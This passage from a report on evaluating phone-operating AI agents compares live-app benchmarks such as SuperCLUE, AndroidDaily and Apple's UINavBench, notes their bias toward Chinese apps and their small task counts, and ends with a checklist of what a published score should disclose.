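SuperCLUE also ranked the agents in a different order from StepFun. Alibaba's MAI-UI-8B finished last on StepFun's AndroidDaily in May, with 9.7%, far behind StepFun's own agents and UI-TARS-1.5. In SuperCLUE's test, MAI-UI comfortably beat StepFun's GELab-Zero and ByteDance's UI-TARS. The two tests used different tasks and different versions of the agents, particularly of UI-TARS, so we can't infer that StepFun set up MAI-UI badly, especially since the ScaleWoB team, which also tested in real apps, ranked it below UI-TARS-1.5.

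SuperCLUE did not test phones as a customer would use them. CNMO calls ZTE's agent close to commercial standard, but the 93% score is for a model run on a shared test rig, not an assistant built into a phone. Trials of products on sale, such as Singh's trial of Gemini on the Pixel 10, cover only a few tasks and don't produce a success rate.

### Apps in English, and on iPhones

Most of the recent live scores come from Chinese apps. MobileWorld-Real uses only Chinese apps, as does MobileBench-OL, on which Wu and colleagues tested 13 agents. AndroidDaily includes apps in Chinese and English, but four products from Chinese companies (the video editor CapCut, the social network RedNote, the video app Douyin and the photo editor Meitu) appear in up to 121 of its 350 tasks. Sui and colleagues don't report its results separately by language.

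*GUI-CEval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark from Xiaomi, makes the opposite complaint, that existing benchmarks are largely English-centric. Both observations can be true, because English dominates the older offline collections and the sandboxes, including AndroidWorld, while Chinese phone makers and AI companies have produced most of the recent tests on live apps.

Researchers sometimes exclude English-language commercial apps from their tests. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) used 119 tasks from the B-MoCA benchmark but left out those in Instagram and Walmart because remote servers control the two apps. This made the experiment more stable but removed the tasks that most resembled live use.

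The most relevant live results for English-language apps on iPhones come from *UINavBench*, by Agrawal, Schoop and colleagues, all Apple employees. Their system reserves a physical iPhone running iOS 18.1 for each attempt, sets up the accounts and data, and lets the agent control the phone remotely. Programs then undo lasting changes, such as a podcast subscription. The team excluded tasks that required payment. To judge each attempt, they combined rules about the text on the screen with questions to a vision-language model. They revised the criteria for each task until the results matched human judgments on a small set of recorded successes and failures.

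The best agent Apple tested completed 40% of the 116 tasks, give or take about nine points. The agents used GPT-4o or an early UI-TARS model, so this result is little evidence of what current models can do. Apple tested other companies' models rather than an assistant of its own, which removes one conflict of interest, but it chose many of its own apps. Some tasks need more than one app, so the published counts add up to 145 app uses, and only 35 of these involve apps from other companies.

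| Kind of app | Tasks in UINavBench | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Amazon (4), Starbucks (3) | Payment |
| Email | Apple's Mail (7) | Gmail and Outlook |
| Travel | Maps (10), the hiking app AllTrails (5) | Apps for booking flights, trains or hotels |
| File storage | Apple's Files (3) | Dropbox and Google Drive |

None of these groups is large enough for a useful score of its own. A 40% success rate on seven email tasks would have a margin of error of about 36 percentage points either way. This test therefore can't show how well a 2026 agent handles Gmail, Dropbox or a booking app on an iPhone. High scores on Chinese Android apps are a poor substitute because the interfaces, login checks and app owners' attitudes all differ.

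### What a score must state

To make a live score comparable with another, its publisher should state:

- the name and version of the task set, the number of tasks, and whether the agent used live apps or recorded screens;
- the exact model, the program around it, and the actions it could use;
- the dates of the test, the phones, the app versions and languages, and how the testers prepared the accounts;
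- the limits on steps and time, the number of attempts per task, and whether the agent had to declare that it had finished;
- the judge's version and instructions, with its false positives and false negatives for each agent;
- the number of passes, failures and environment errors, with the result of every task;
- who ran the test, whether they also developed or trained any of the agents, and which scores they copied from another publication.
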